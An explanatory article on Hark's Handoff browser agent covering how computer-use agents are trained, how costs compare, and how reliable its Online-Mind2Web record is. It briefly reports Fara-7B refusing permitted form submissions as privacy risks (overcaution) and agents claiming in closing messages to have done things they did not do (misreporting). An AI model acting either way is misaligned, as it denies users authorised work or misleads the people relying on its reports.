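# Hark Pro: a personal agent that operates a computer for its user

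## What a computer-use agent is and how one is trained

Hark launched Hark Pro, a consumer AI agent, on 6 October 2026. When a user types a request, the product's Handoff feature starts a computer in the cloud, opens the necessary website and clicks through it. *This Startup Led by an Ex-Apple Designer Thinks a GUI for AI* (Wong, 2026) describes a demonstration in which Handoff spent several minutes on a DoorDash food order and left the user only to confirm the payment.

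Handoff is a computer-use agent, meaning an AI system that operates software through its screen, mouse and keyboard, as a person does.

### The loop

The model inside such an agent takes in images and text and produces text, so it cannot click on anything by itself. Ordinary software around the model, called the harness, takes a screenshot and sends it to the model with the user's goal. The harness interprets the model's reply as a command, carries it out and takes a new screenshot to start the next round. The loop ends when the model's reply marks the task as finished or contains a question for the user.

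*Fara-1.5* (Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail one such loop, used by a family of Microsoft browser agents whose weights anyone can download. At each step Fara1.5 receives the request, the text of all its earlier thoughts and actions, the three most recent screenshots and a shortened form of the page's address. It then writes a brief thought and chooses one of 17 actions. Ten are mouse and keyboard actions, such as clicking at given coordinates, scrolling or typing. Three are browser shortcuts for opening an address, running a search and going back. The other four let the agent wait for a page to load, note down a fact, ask the user something, or stop and give its answer. The agent needs to note facts down because old screenshots drop out of its input. Microsoft tried several limits and found that three screenshots gave the best balance between success and the number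 of tokens used. Tokens are the small units of text or image data in which model use is measured and priced.

Awadallah and colleagues print one hotel search in full. The user wants a room at the Legoland Hotel in Carlsbad, California, through the travel site Orbitz, from 30 October to 2 November, and wants to know if there is none. The agent needed 16 actions, which come to six moves:

1. It starts on the Bing home page and goes straight to orbitz.com, since the request names that site.
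2. It clicks the search field, types the hotel's name and clicks the matching suggestion.
3. It opens the calendar and clicks the arrow four times, until October appears.
4. It clicks the two dates and then the search button.
5. It types the hotel's name again into a filter and clicks on the hotel's entry.
6. It reads "We are sold out" there and ends the run with that answer.

Each of the four clicks on the calendar arrow takes the agent a full round, with a new screenshot and a new thought. A person would hardly notice making them, but these repeated rounds are much of the reason such agents are slow. Booking a restaurant table works the same way, except that a successful booking continues to a form for the guest's name and telephone number and a button that commits the user to the reservation. Microsoft calls such moments critical points and trains Fara1.5 to stop there and ask, unless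 the user has already supplied the details and given permission.

### APIs, page structure and screenshots

Instead of clicking, an agent can use some services more directly through an API, an interface that lets one program use another without going through its screen. The agent sends a structured request (two people, Friday, 19:00) and gets a structured answer. It can't misclick, and the exchange takes few tokens and usually little time. But this works only if the service's owner has built an API and opened it to outsiders, and few restaurants or dental practices have.

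A browser agent can also read the DOM, the tree of headings, fields and buttons that the browser builds from the site's code. The agent can then pick a button by its label instead of estimating its position on the screen. This works on many sites that offer no API. It works less well on pages that rely heavily on visual elements, change dynamically or convey meaning through their layout. Andreux, Bakler and colleagues (2025) list these weaknesses in *Surfer 2*, a report on an agent from the French firm H Company, and their own agent works from screenshots alone. Awadallah and colleagues add that the code of real websites is often irregular. The DOM of a large page can also take up a great many tokens, and it changes when the owner redesigns the site. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) reports that such redesigns broke the scoring scripts of a well-known agent test, because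 the scripts looked for elements in the old page code. An agent that depends on page code can fail for the same reason.

Screenshots give an agent the widest reach, because it can attempt anything a person can see and click, including in desktop programs. But every step requires a model call with images, and the model sometimes identifies the right button and clicks beside it, an error that the other routes avoid. Awadallah and colleagues find such misses among the more frequent errors of both their own agents and the much larger model that taught them. XLANG Lab also encountered shops and search engines that blocked agents as robots or showed them CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to tell people from programs, so an agent cannot always use a page it can see.

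The argument for clicking is therefore that it lets an agent use more software. Andreux and colleagues point out that much software has no API and can only be operated through the screen. Wong, watching the DoorDash order, remarked that he could have placed it faster himself. He saw more use in requests such as finding a nearby dentist who accepts a given insurance and has a good rating. That requires reading many small websites with no common interface, which an agent can do while the user does something else.

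Many systems combine mouse and keyboard control with code or text commands. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* presents a model that can write code to drive a browser and can also issue mouse and keyboard commands in response to screenshots. *Mage-VL-Cowork* (2026) describes training an agent to choose between clicking and a command line. The training starts with clicking because an agent that clicks poorly would learn to avoid it instead of choosing between two methods it has mastered.

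### The stages of training

Developers usually build a computer-use agent from a model that has already been through pre-training. In this long first stage, the model learns from very large collections of data to predict text and, in this case, to interpret images. It can then read a web page and describe what a calendar is for, but it has had little practice deciding where to click next.

Some developers add a stage called mid-training, or continual pre-training, which trains the model on large amounts of material about screens before refining its behaviour. In *HyMobileAgent* (2026), which describes a phone agent, this stage uses about 50 billion tokens of recorded actions and roughly 300 billion tokens of general and specialised material. The aim is to give the model a basic grasp of how an observation leads to a decision and then to an action. The terms are not settled. *GUI-CIDER* (2026),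 for example, attributes the agent's ability to perceive a screen and locate things on it to pre-training, and uses mid-training to add knowledge of the world.

Supervised fine-tuning is imitation. The developer collects trajectories, which are complete recordings of a task with every screen and every action, and cuts them into single steps. *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* (2026) writes out the quantity that this stage minimises for each step:

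$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{k} \log p_\theta(y_k \mid y_{<k}, o_t, h_t, x)$$

Here $x$ is the task, $h_t$ is the recent history, $o_t$ is the current screen, and $y$ is the recorded response, which includes both the thought and the action and is taken token by token. The sum shrinks as the model $\theta$ gives a higher probability to what the demonstrator wrote. In Fara1.5, click coordinates are ordinary tokens, so the model learns where to click by learning to write the correct numbers.

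An agent trained only to imitate can score well on the formula and still fail its user. In the hotel search, it might copy 15 of the 16 actions but click the wrong arrival date. It may also reach a screen that appears in no demonstration, where it has nothing to copy. Reinforcement learning addresses both problems. The agent attempts whole tasks in a live or simulated environment, and the reward depends on whether it completes them. *UI-Mate* (2026) credits this stage with improving long-range planning, tracking of what has already happened and recovery from errors. Fine-tuning still has to come first, because an agent that cannot yet produce valid actions would almost never earn a reward.

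Each stage of training uses less data than the one before, and the data is more carefully selected. *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* (2026), on another phone agent, reports 15 billion tokens for continual pre-training, 5 billion tokens of expert-checked data for fine-tuning, and a little over a thousand instructions for reinforcement learning. The scarce resource in the last stage is a reliable way to tell whether the agent succeeded. After months of repairing their own test, XLANG Lab's staff concluded that "providing reliable rewards consumes more human resources than we imagined".

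### Fara1.5, an openly documented example

Microsoft's account of training Fara1.5 is a useful comparison for Hark's training of Handoff, which the next section covers, because it describes the data, the recipe and the failures. The models come in three sizes, with 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Each starts from a model of the same size in Alibaba's open Qwen3.5 series. Microsoft used only supervised fine-tuning, without reinforcement learning. Training the 9-billion-parameter model took about four days on 32 Nvidia B200 chips.

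Recordings of people at work are slow and expensive to collect, so Microsoft used a stronger model to produce demonstrations. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 attempted the tasks with nearly the same set of actions that Fara1.5 would later use, while another model played the user and answered GPT-5.4's questions. Microsoft did not let GPT-5.4 skip a site's menus by constructing elaborate web addresses, because the smaller models could not have copied that and would have learned nothing about the menus.

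Only part of the training could take place on live websites, because an untrained agent should not be buying real flights or sending messages to strangers. For those tasks Microsoft built six imitation services, including an email client, a calendar and a marketplace. A coding agent wrote each one from recordings of people using the real service, and human testers sent it back for repairs, typically three to five times. Because Microsoft controlled the database behind each site, it could compare the records before and after a run to check whether the agent had made the intended change and no other.

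A demonstration entered the training set only if it passed checks for correctness, efficiency and asking the user at the right moments. By May 2026 the pipeline and its predecessor had collected about 1.57 million steps. Recordings from live websites make up 60% of the final mix, the imitation services 12.8%, and form-filling and exchanges with the user 12.5%. The rest is mostly practice in locating items on a screen and answering questions about images.

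Awadallah and colleagues report these success rates, in per cent, with a language model as the judge:

| Model | WebVoyager | Online-Mind2Web | WebTailBench v1.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fara-7B (2025) | 73.5 | 34.1 | 24.1 |
| Fara1.5-4B | 80.8 | 57.3 | 27.4 |
| Fara1.5-9B | 86.6 | 63.4 | 32.3 |
| Fara1.5-27B | 89.3 | 72.3 | 40.2 |
| GPT-5.4 as teacher | 93.4 | 83.4 | 57.4 |

WebVoyager covers 15 popular sites, Online-Mind2Web has 300 tasks on 136 live sites, and WebTailBench is Microsoft's own collection of less common errands. (*Fara1.5*, the team's web page by Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues, gives the largest model's WebVoyager score as 88.6 instead of 89.3.) The teacher's row shows roughly the best this method can achieve, because a model trained purely by imitation is unlikely to outdo what it imitates. The last column deserves more attention than the first. On the less common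 errands, even the largest Fara1.5 reached the right final state in only two cases out of five, and on all three tests success fell as runs grew longer.

Training on the imitation services clearly improved performance. On tasks there that were held back from training, the older Fara-7B, which had learned only from the open web, averaged 18.8%, while the new 9-billion-parameter model averaged 71.8%. Form filling also improved sharply. When the user had given all the details and permission to submit, Fara-7B completed none of the test forms because it treated nearly every one as a privacy risk. A model trained on the new form data completed about 80%. These results show that models need specific examples to learn when to ask the user, and that too much caution can also make them fail.

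### Computer-use agents before Hark

*OSWorld* (2024) introduced the field's leading test in April 2024, before any large laboratory had released a computer-use product. The test has 369 tasks on a real desktop computer, in programs such as a browser, a spreadsheet and an image editor, and uses scripts to check the results. People complete about 72% of the tasks. Anthropic released computer use for its Claude models in October 2024, and OpenAI released Operator, a browser agent, in January 2025. Scores rose quickly from a low base. In July 2025 XLANG Lab, which maintains OSWorld, corrected about 300 faults in the test and reran the leading systems under the name OSWorld-Verified. OpenAI's GPT-4o, a general model from 2024, scored about 5%, Claude 4 Sonnet 43.9%, and the best system, which combined several models, 60.76%.

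The leading models passed the human score early in 2026. According to heise online's *GPT-5.4*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 72.7% on its release, just above the human score of 72.4%, and OpenAI reported 75.0% for GPT-5.4 in March. By 7 August, two months before Hark Pro came out, Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard*, a copy of the official table, listed Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% and the top agent at 90.2%.

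Those scores depend on how a test measures success. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) split more than 300 tasks into over 2,800 subgoals and graded the steps toward the result as well as the result itself. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7% on it, against 83.4% on OSWorld. Steelman Labs, a startup in the field, argues in *Computer use is far from solved* (2026) that older tests made agents look better than they were by using mostly static environments and clean text descriptions of the screen. It cites a best result of 20.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a successor with much longer tasks.

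## March to August 2026: Hark's founding and its first agent

Brett Adcock started Hark in late 2025, and the company introduced itself to the public in March 2026. The Information first reported on the company, drawing on a memo that Adcock had sent to employees and investors of Figure, his robotics company. Kalil relays in *Figure AI CEO Launches New $100M Embodied AI Lab* that Adcock was paying for the lab with $100 million of his own money and that its computing cluster had just started running.

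Adcock's earlier companies were in different fields. The Next Web's *Brett Adcock’s AI hardware startup Hark raises $700m at $6bn valuation* lists Vettery, a recruiting marketplace that the staffing group Adecco bought for $100 million, and Archer Aviation, an electric aircraft maker that went public in 2021. Another, Cover, works on school security. Figure, which Adcock still runs, builds humanoid robots. Investors valued it at $39 billion in 2025, according to Observer's *Flying Car Billionaire Brett Adcock Launches Startup to Build Personal A.I* (2026).

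Hark and Figure are separate companies that share a campus. By March, Hark was training its models on Figure's robots, but TechCrunch could not determine why (*Meet the former Apple designer building a new AI interface at Hark*, 2026). A person familiar with the companies' plans told TechCrunch that there was no intention to combine them.

The former Apple designer in that title is Abidur Chowdhury, Hark's head of design. Chowdhury worked at Apple as an industrial designer for seven years, presented the iPhone Air at its September 2025 event and left two months later. Observer also names five researchers from Meta's Superintelligence Lab and two long-serving Apple hardware staff among the early hires. Hark had about 45 people in March and expected 100 by mid-year; in May it had 70.

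That month Hark closed its Series A, usually a startup's first large round of outside investment, and announced that it had raised over $700 million at a post-money valuation of $6 billion. That valuation includes the new cash, so the investors received roughly 12% of the company. Parkway Venture Capital led the round, and Nvidia and the investment arms of AMD, Intel and Qualcomm joined it. The Next Web suggests that having chipmakers as shareholders could help Hark obtain processors when they are scarce. TechCrunch's *Hark raises $700M Series A for its secretive ‘universal’ AI interface* (2026) reported that the money would pay for recruitment, computing power and components.

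### The case for building models, software and devices together

Hark's pitch to investors was that one company should build the AI model, the software around it and the device it runs on. People now use AI mostly through chat windows on phones and laptops whose basic design is decades old, and Hark criticized such systems in its announcement for having no lasting memory of their user. Chowdhury told TechCrunch in March that intelligence should be built into the "base layer" of a device rather than added as another app or website. His example tasks were filling in forms, moving information between devices and booking travel.

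This has some merit, because an assistant that is supposed to anticipate needs has to know what its user is doing, and on an ordinary phone the maker of the operating system decides how much one app can learn from the others. A company with its own device could decide that for itself. The Next Web adds that Adcock has shipped hardware before, and that designing models and hardware together from the start is the approach most likely to produce something rivals can't easily copy.

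Earlier AI devices have done poorly, however. The Next Web cites Humane's AI Pin, which became the cautionary tale of 2024, and the Rabbit R1, which did little better. Both companies designed their device and software together, so integration alone was evidently not enough. A device that listens and watches also records the people around its owner. When TechCrunch asked Chowdhury in May how Hark would deal with that, he only smiled and said that a solution would make a great product. He had earlier said he was uncomfortable with pins and other wearables with cameras.

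Hark planned to introduce its models first, in the summer, and hardware soon after. *Figure AI Founder Bets on ‘Family’ of AI Devices with New Venture* (Curry, 2026) reported that Adcock had a family of devices in mind. In August, Hark showed a browser agent that needs no special device and builds on a model Hark did not pre-train. The agent may be a good product, but it provides little evidence about whether the integrated approach works.

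### How Handoff works

Hark (2026) announced Handoff in a press release on 5 August. The sample tasks were ordering dinner through DoorDash or Uber Eats, comparing and booking flights with three US airlines, and finding and messaging job candidates on LinkedIn. Hark chose to start with the web because, according to its internal research, 74.9% of computer use happens in a browser. Hark did not explain in the press release how it measured this.

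The cloud computer that Hark starts for each request has its own browser and file system, according to VentureBeat's *AI startup Hark unveils first product*. Other reports of the preview also describe a terminal, a window for typed commands. The agent uses a cursor and keyboard, in the usual loop of taking screenshots and issuing commands.

The file system and terminal matter when a task involves more than one site. To submit last month's phone bill to an employer's expenses page, for example, the agent can open the phone company's site, save the bill as a file, rename or compress it with a terminal command, and upload it to the expenses page. An agent confined to a single browser tab would have nowhere to save the bill before uploading it.

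In January, Bloomberg's *Google Chrome’s AI Agent Can Now Browse Web on Behalf of Users* (2026) covered Google's auto browse, which works inside the user's own Chrome browser. In March, Orland's *Claude Code can now take over your computer to complete tasks* (2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Code and Claude Cowork can take over the user's own desktop. Hark's agent is closer to OpenAI's Operator, which also used a remote browser. OpenAI released Operator as a research preview to its Pro subscribers in the United States.

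Because the work happens on a remote machine, the user can close the laptop while the agent works, and a mistaken command can't delete the user's own files. Hark can also run several browsers at once. Chowdhury gave Wong the example of finding a dentist, where the agent would go through many practices' websites in parallel.

The drawback is that the cloud browser on a new virtual computer starts without the shop and airline logins, saved addresses and past orders in the user's own browser. Handoff therefore lets users connect their existing accounts, so the agent can order to the right address and pay with a stored card. This carries the same security risks as giving anyone a login.

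Mehta reports in *Hark previews its browser use agent for completing tasks* that Handoff uses both page structure and images to work out what to click and where to type. The combination is sensible because the page code guards against misplaced clicks and the images make up for irregular code, though it requires more input at each step. Neither the press release nor Mehta's report explains how Handoff combines the two, or which it relies on when they conflict.

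Hark told Mehta that Handoff can easily handle sites with no official API, and named Target, Walmart, OpenTable and LinkedIn. Some of these companies do offer APIs to approved partners, so VentureBeat's wording, that few websites have *publicly accessible* APIs, is more accurate. It still supports Hark's argument, because a consumer's assistant can't count on a partnership with every company.

Adcock demonstrated the agent in a video by asking it to put together a bouquet. He specified some of the flowers and left others to the florist's choice, so the agent had to interpret a vague instruction as well as operate the shop's menus. Mehta points out that the video shows only part of the process, so viewers can't judge how well the agent did.

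The press release makes the more ambitious claim that Handoff can work out how to use websites it has never encountered. Agents tend to do worse in unfamiliar situations, as Fara1.5 did on less common errands. A florist's order form is a reasonable way to demonstrate this ability, but a small dental practice's booking page from 2012 would be a better test.

### How Hark trained it

Mehta reports that Handoff runs on a post-trained model, meaning an existing model that has been trained further. The reported training methods are the usual two, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Mehta also reports that Hark planned to do mid-training next and then pre-train a model later in 2026.

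Hark was therefore working through the training stages in reverse, and each time it moves back a stage, it will have to repeat the later ones on the new model. Hark told Mehta that starting with post-training lets it refine its data pipeline, training infrastructure and techniques more quickly. This is plausible, because fine-tuning can take only days, as it did for the middle-sized Fara1.5, so a team can correct a bad batch of demonstrations before it spends months on pre-training. Hark can also reuse the recordings and the automatic checks of success for the next model.

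Observer reported in March that an agreement with Nvidia would bring thousands of processors online for Hark in April, for both pre-training and post-training.

VentureBeat noted in August that Hark had not specified which base model it started from or what training data it used. As of early December 2026, the base model's name does not appear to be public, nor does any news that the pre-training has begun.

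Because Hark hasn't named Handoff's base model, it is hard to tell how much of the agent's ability is Hark's own work. Microsoft says it built Fara1.5 on the open Qwen3.5 because a stronger base model gives a better starting point and higher final performance. Anyone can test the original Qwen3.5 against Fara1.5 to see what Microsoft's training added, but that comparison is impossible for Handoff. If Handoff does very well because of an excellent borrowed model, it might do worse, at least for a while, when Hark moves it to the first model of its own.

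Accounts of how long the work took also differ, from six months in some reports to "the better part of a year" in the press release. Both could be right, though no public source confirms this. About nine months passed between the first news of Hark and the preview, and the press release's figure covers time spent on browser-related AI capabilities in general. Six months may cover only the work on Handoff itself.

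### The next-action claim

Hark also told Mehta that large language models predict the next token, while its model can predict the next action, such as a click or keyboard input at a specific place. Taken literally, the contrast is weak, because an action can itself consist of tokens.

Fara1.5, for example, writes out its clicks in ordinary tokens. The probability that such a model chooses a given action is the product of the probabilities of the tokens that spell it out:

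$$p_\theta(a_t \mid o_t, h_t, x) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} p_\theta(y_k \mid y_{<k}, o_t, h_t, x)$$

Here $a_t$ is the action at step $t$ and $y_1$ to $y_K$ are its tokens. As before, $x$ is the task, $h_t$ the recent history, $o_t$ the current screen and $\theta$ the model. A model trained this way predicts the next action by predicting its tokens one at a time. If this is all Hark means, its claim is also true of Fara1.5, and Operator was already turning screenshots into clicks and keystrokes in January 2025.

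The claim would be more informative if Hark had changed the form in which the model gives its actions. When a model spells out coordinates, the fine-tuning formula doesn't account for how far a wrong click lands from the correct one. Suppose the demonstrator clicked at 523 pixels from the left, and the model writes one digit per token. The answers 524 and 923 each have one wrong digit, but 524 would have hit the button, while 923 would have landed on the other side of the screen. A model that outputs a point on the screen directly could learn from the distance between its click and the correct one.

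Some developers use a separate model to work out where to click. The developer blog sdan describes an agent in which a reasoning model writes something like "click the blue Submit button at the bottom". A small second model, which does no planning, takes this description and the screenshot and returns the exact coordinates, so the reasoning model doesn't have to deal with pixels.

Hark might also have trained its model to choose each action directly from the screen, without first writing a brief thought as Fara1.5 does. This would save output tokens and time, which would fit Hark's claim that Handoff is faster than its competitors, but it would probably weaken planning on long tasks. Or the phrase could refer to reinforcement learning on whole tasks, though UI-Mate and several other agents learn that way too.

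The available evidence about Handoff favours the ordinary reading. Hark began with an existing model, most likely one that produces text from text and images, and such models predict tokens. Handoff is also priced per output token, which suggests that it produces them. Hark's connection with Figure makes a different design conceivable, since robot-control software often outputs movements directly, but neither the press release nor the August coverage describes such a design. Until Hark publishes the architecture, "predicts the next action" is best read as describing what every computer-use agent does.

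### Token prices and the cost of a task

According to the press release, Handoff will cost less than a tenth as much per token as comparable models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Reports in August gave its price as $0.18 per million input tokens and $2.37 per million output tokens, compared with $5 and $30 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. By these figures, GPT-5.5 costs about 28 times as much for input and 13 times as much for output, so Handoff costs less than a tenth as much for any mix of the two.

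Browsing uses far more input than output, because the harness sends the screen and the history again at every step. A task with 500,000 input tokens and 20,000 output tokens could consist of 50 steps, each with 10,000 tokens in and 400 out. At the reported prices it would cost:

| | Handoff | GPT-5.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 500,000 input tokens | $0.09 | $2.50 |
| 20,000 output tokens | $0.05 | $0.60 |
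| Total | $0.14 | $3.10 |

Handoff comes out about 23 times cheaper. But this assumes that both agents use the same number of tokens and that both succeed, and neither assumption is safe. What a user or a company really wants to know is the cost per completed task, which is roughly

$$C = \frac{n_{\text{in}}\,p_{\text{in}} + n_{\text{out}}\,p_{\text{out}} + v}{s}$$

where $n_{\text{in}}$ and $n_{\text{out}}$ are the tokens used in one attempt, $p_{\text{in}}$ and $p_{\text{out}}$ are their prices, $v$ is the cost of running the virtual computer, and $s$ is the share of attempts that succeed. Hark's promise concerns only the two prices. The formula is also generous to unreliable agents, because it treats a failure as something the user notices and simply repeats. A flight booked for the wrong day costs a good deal more than the tokens.

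The number of tokens depends heavily on the harness. According to sdan, a full-screen image takes up six tiles of 170 tokens each in OpenAI's GPT-5 agent, or 1,020 tokens. Over 50 steps, a harness that keeps only the three latest screenshots sends about 150,000 tokens of images. One that keeps them all sends the first screenshot 50 times, the second 49 times and so on, for a total of 1.3 million tokens. With the same model and token price, the images cost almost nine times as much in the second harness. Different companies' models also divide text and images into tokens differently, so a million tokens may hold more content in one model than in another.

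HAL, a Princeton University leaderboard that records agents' costs and scores, has measured this effect. Its page *Claude Sonnet 4 High (May 2025)* lists two runs of the same model on Online-Mind2Web, at the same token prices but with different harnesses. The run with the Browser-Use harness cost $1,609.92 and completed 39.33% of the 300 tasks, or about $13.64 per completed task. The run with SeeAct cost $326.41 and completed 36.67%, or about $2.97 per completed task. The model dates from 2025, but the reason for the gap also applies to newer models.

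How long a model reasons also affects its cost. For AssistantBench, a test of time-consuming web research, HAL's page *Browser Use* lists a cost of $385.43 for Claude Opus 4.1 at its standard setting and $779.72 at its high setting. OpenAI's small o4-mini, also at its high setting and in the same harness, cost $16.39 and scored higher than both. This gives some support to Hark's approach, since it shows that a cheaper model can perform better.

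OpenAI and other providers also charge less for input when a request begins with text that the model has recently processed, as an agent's requests often do. If nine tenths of the input in the example qualified for a 90% discount, the GPT-5.5 task would cost about $1.08 instead of $3.10. That would be about eight times the cost of using Handoff, assuming that Handoff's price stayed the same. If GPT-5.5 also finished the job in half as many tokens, it would cost about four times as much as Handoff.

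So Handoff is probably cheaper per task, though by a smaller factor than the difference in token prices. Only a very low success rate would cancel this advantage, and Handoff scored 97.67% on Online-Mind2Web, according to the leaderboard reproduced by Careerflow. A low cost is also technically plausible, because an agent that only operates websites, such as Fara1.5, can be much smaller than GPT-5.5, a general model that also handles programming and science.

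The reported price may not reflect Hark's costs, however, because a company with $700 million in new funding can afford to sell below cost while it looks for customers. In August outsiders could not compare the prices with an actual bill, since Handoff had a waiting list and no paying users. Hark also claims to be faster than its rivals, but VentureBeat notes that Hark timed the competing models in its own test environment and that nobody had repeated the measurements.

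## August 2026: what Handoff's test scores show

In its August press release, Hark called Handoff's 97.67% on Online-Mind2Web the "top-ever score". In the headline, it described Handoff as the "World's Best Web-Browsing AI Agent". Hark also ran two tests of its own, and an OpenAI model did better than Handoff on one of them.

### How Online-Mind2Web works

Researchers at Ohio State University and the University of California, Berkeley built the test in 2025 because they doubted developers' reported scores. Several agents had scored close to 90% on WebVoyager, then the most widely used test on live websites. In *An Illusion of Progress?*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) checked how hard WebVoyager was by writing a deliberately simple agent that typed a query into Google, opened one of the results and looked for the answer there. The agent solved 51% of a sample of 100 tasks, so about half of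 WebVoyager required almost no navigation.

For the new test, the researchers drew 650 tasks at random from Mind2Web, an older crowdsourced collection, and found that 47% were invalid or had outdated reference solutions. They kept 167 tasks that differed from one another as much as possible, rewrote another 24, took 34 from a related collection and wrote 75 new ones for busy websites. They left out vague instructions and sites whose bot protection would have stopped an agent. The simple search agent solved only 22% of a sample from this set.

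The difficulty grades depend on how many steps a person needed. In the original set, the 83 easy tasks took up to five steps, the 143 medium tasks took six to ten, and the 74 hard tasks took at least eleven. Müller gives an example of each in *How we built the best browser agent with Auto-Research*. An easy task is to open the reviews of a recipe with beef sirloin. A medium one is to find full-time legal jobs in San Diego County that pay at least $4,000 a month. A hard one is to find the cheapest package of hotel, flight and car from New York to San Francisco for two adults and a six-year-old, with free breakfast and a spa.

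Each task begins on a specified website, and the agent may not switch to Google. A run succeeds only if it meets every requirement of the task, so an agent that finds legal jobs in the right county but omits the minimum salary fails. In the original study, at least two people judged every run from the task, the recorded actions and the screenshots, and a third settled any disagreement. They ignored the agent's closing message because agents sometimes report doing things they did not do.

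OpenAI's Operator completed 61.3% of the tasks, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 completed 56.3%, and the other four agents completed about 30% each. Wrongly set filters or sort orders accounted for 57.7% of Operator's errors. On average, the agents' success rates fell by 31.6 percentage points from easy to medium tasks and by another 15.4 from medium to hard.

### Human graders and model judges

Grading 300 runs by hand takes a long time, so Xue and colleagues also built WebJudge. It is a model judge, a language model that decides in place of a person whether an agent completed its task. WebJudge first lists the task's requirements, such as the location and minimum rating of a restaurant. It then rates every screenshot for relevance and keeps only the most relevant, because a long run can produce more than 100 images, too many for the model to handle at once. Finally, it compares the requirements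 with those screenshots and the recorded actions.

With OpenAI's o4-mini as the underlying model, WebJudge agreed with people on 85.7% of runs, and its success rates differed from theirs by an average of 3.8 percentage points. The success rates were this close because mistakes in opposite directions cancel out. For Operator, people passed 184 runs and WebJudge passed 175, but they disagreed about 49, so WebJudge must have rejected 29 runs that people accepted and accepted 20 that people rejected. WebJudge is accurate enough to distinguish an agent that completes 60% of tasks from one that completes 30%, but not two agents whose scores differ by a few tasks.

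The gap was often wider for later agents. Steel.dev, which collects published scores for the test, lists these results as percentages. Yutori, the company that makes Navigator, reported the human scores for the other three agents.

| Agent | Human graders | WebJudge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Navigator n1 | 78.7 | 64.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Computer Use | 69.0 | 57.3 |
| Claude 4.0 | 61.0 | 47.7 |
| Claude 4.5 | 55.0 | 59.3 |

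Human graders scored Claude 4.0 six points higher than Claude 4.5, while WebJudge scored it almost twelve points lower. The OSU NLP Group, the Ohio State team that maintains the test, therefore keeps separate leaderboards for human and automatic grading.

Careerflow, which sells human evaluation and data labelling, became the official human grader on 1 July 2026 (Kohli, 2026, *Careerflow is now the official human evaluation partner for Online Mind2Web*). Several reviewers judge each run independently, a quality check resolves their disagreements, and a final review confirms the result. Careerflow's *Assessing the Real State of Web Agents* lists a fee of $3,500 for all 300 runs, part of which goes to the OSU group. Both organisations therefore earn money from submissions, but the listed fee doesn't depend on the score, so this seems a minor conflict of interest.

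A greater weakness is that the reviewers work from recordings supplied by the developer. They can tell whether a recorded run succeeded, but not whether the developer chose it from several attempts. The tasks are also public. The OSU NLP Group asks developers not to train on them, but it has no obvious way to enforce this. Nothing suggests that Hark picked its best runs or trained on the tasks, and the same doubts apply to every other entry.

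### A lead of one task

Handoff was still first in the copy of the official ranking that Careerflow displayed on 22 November 2026. These are four of its entries, in per cent:

| Agent | Easy | Medium | Hard | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Handoff | 100 | 95.04 | 100 | 97.67 |
| Navigator n1.5 | 100 | 96.5 | 96.1 | 97.3 |
| Navigator n1 | 90.1 | 76.2 | 71.1 | 78.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Computer Use | 77.1 | 71.3 | 55.4 | 69.0 |

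Handoff's overall score means that it completed 293 of the 300 tasks. Navigator n1.5 completed 292, so Handoff leads by one task.

A 95% confidence interval gives an idea of how much luck could matter. It is the range of underlying success rates that fit the result reasonably well, treating the 300 tasks as a random sample of similar ones. A standard formula, the Wilson interval, is

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

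where $\hat p$ is the observed success rate, $n$ is the number of tasks and $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For Handoff, with $\hat p = 293/300$, it runs from 95.3% to 98.9%. For Navigator n1.5 it runs from 94.8% to 98.6%, so the two ranges are nearly the same.

Comparing the agents task by task also gives little evidence that Handoff is better. All seven of its failures were on medium tasks, while Navigator's eight appear to have been on five medium tasks and three hard ones. If both agents faced the same tasks, Handoff completed at least three that Navigator failed, and Navigator completed at least two that Handoff failed. If they had no failures in common, those numbers rise to eight and seven. Neither split is stronger evidence of a real difference between the agents than three heads in five tosses is of a biased coin.

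The agents may not have faced exactly the same tasks. A score of 95.04% corresponds to 134 of 141 medium tasks, but the original set had 143, and no whole number of tasks out of 143 gives that percentage. The maintainers replace tasks that stop working, which has probably changed the group sizes. The agents are only one task apart, so a single replacement could decide which comes first.

Handoff completed every hard task but failed seven medium ones, which is odd. If seven failures were scattered at random across the test, all of them would land on medium tasks only about once in 200 times. The failures may have a common cause, such as one awkward website or one type of filter. The difficulty grades measure the length of a task, and a short task on a confusing site can be harder than a long one on a clear site.

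#### Which OpenAI model Handoff beat

Press reports disagree about which OpenAI model is in this comparison. Some say GPT-5.5, but Enterprise DNA (2026) names GPT-5.4, with a score of 92.8, and so does VentureBeat. GPT-5.4 is almost certainly correct. The confusion probably arose because Hark used GPT-5.5 in its price comparison and its own tests.

However, two different GPT-5.4 systems have nearly the same score. ACT-2, an agent that the company Enhans built on GPT-5.4, has a reported score of 92.7%. Steel.dev lists OpenAI's own setup at 93.0%, which looks like a rounded version of the 92.8% in the press. Steel.dev also says that OpenAI used a different judge, which works from screenshots, and did not publish the raw data.

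Careerflow's copy of the leaderboard lists ACT-2 at 57.3%, with 81.9% on easy tasks, 54.5% on medium and 35.1% on hard. Steel.dev gives the same four numbers for ACT-1, an Enhans agent from August 2025, so somebody probably copied the wrong row. If 92.7% is the correct score, ACT-2 completed 278 tasks, 15 fewer than Handoff, and a difference of that size is unlikely to be luck.

GPT-5.4 also scored 83.4% in Microsoft's harness with WebJudge as the grader. The same model's scores on this test have therefore ranged from 83% to 93%, depending on the judge and the software around the model. For the same reason, Handoff's human-graded 97.67% isn't directly comparable with the 72.3% scored by Microsoft's largest Fara1.5 model, although grading alone probably doesn't explain a 25-point gap.

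#### Other claims to the record

Handoff's score was lower than the 100% that the company Nanite Foundry was already advertising for its browser agent, Blink, in February 2026. Careerflow reviewed Blink's runs too, and its case study says that Blink "reports a perfect score".

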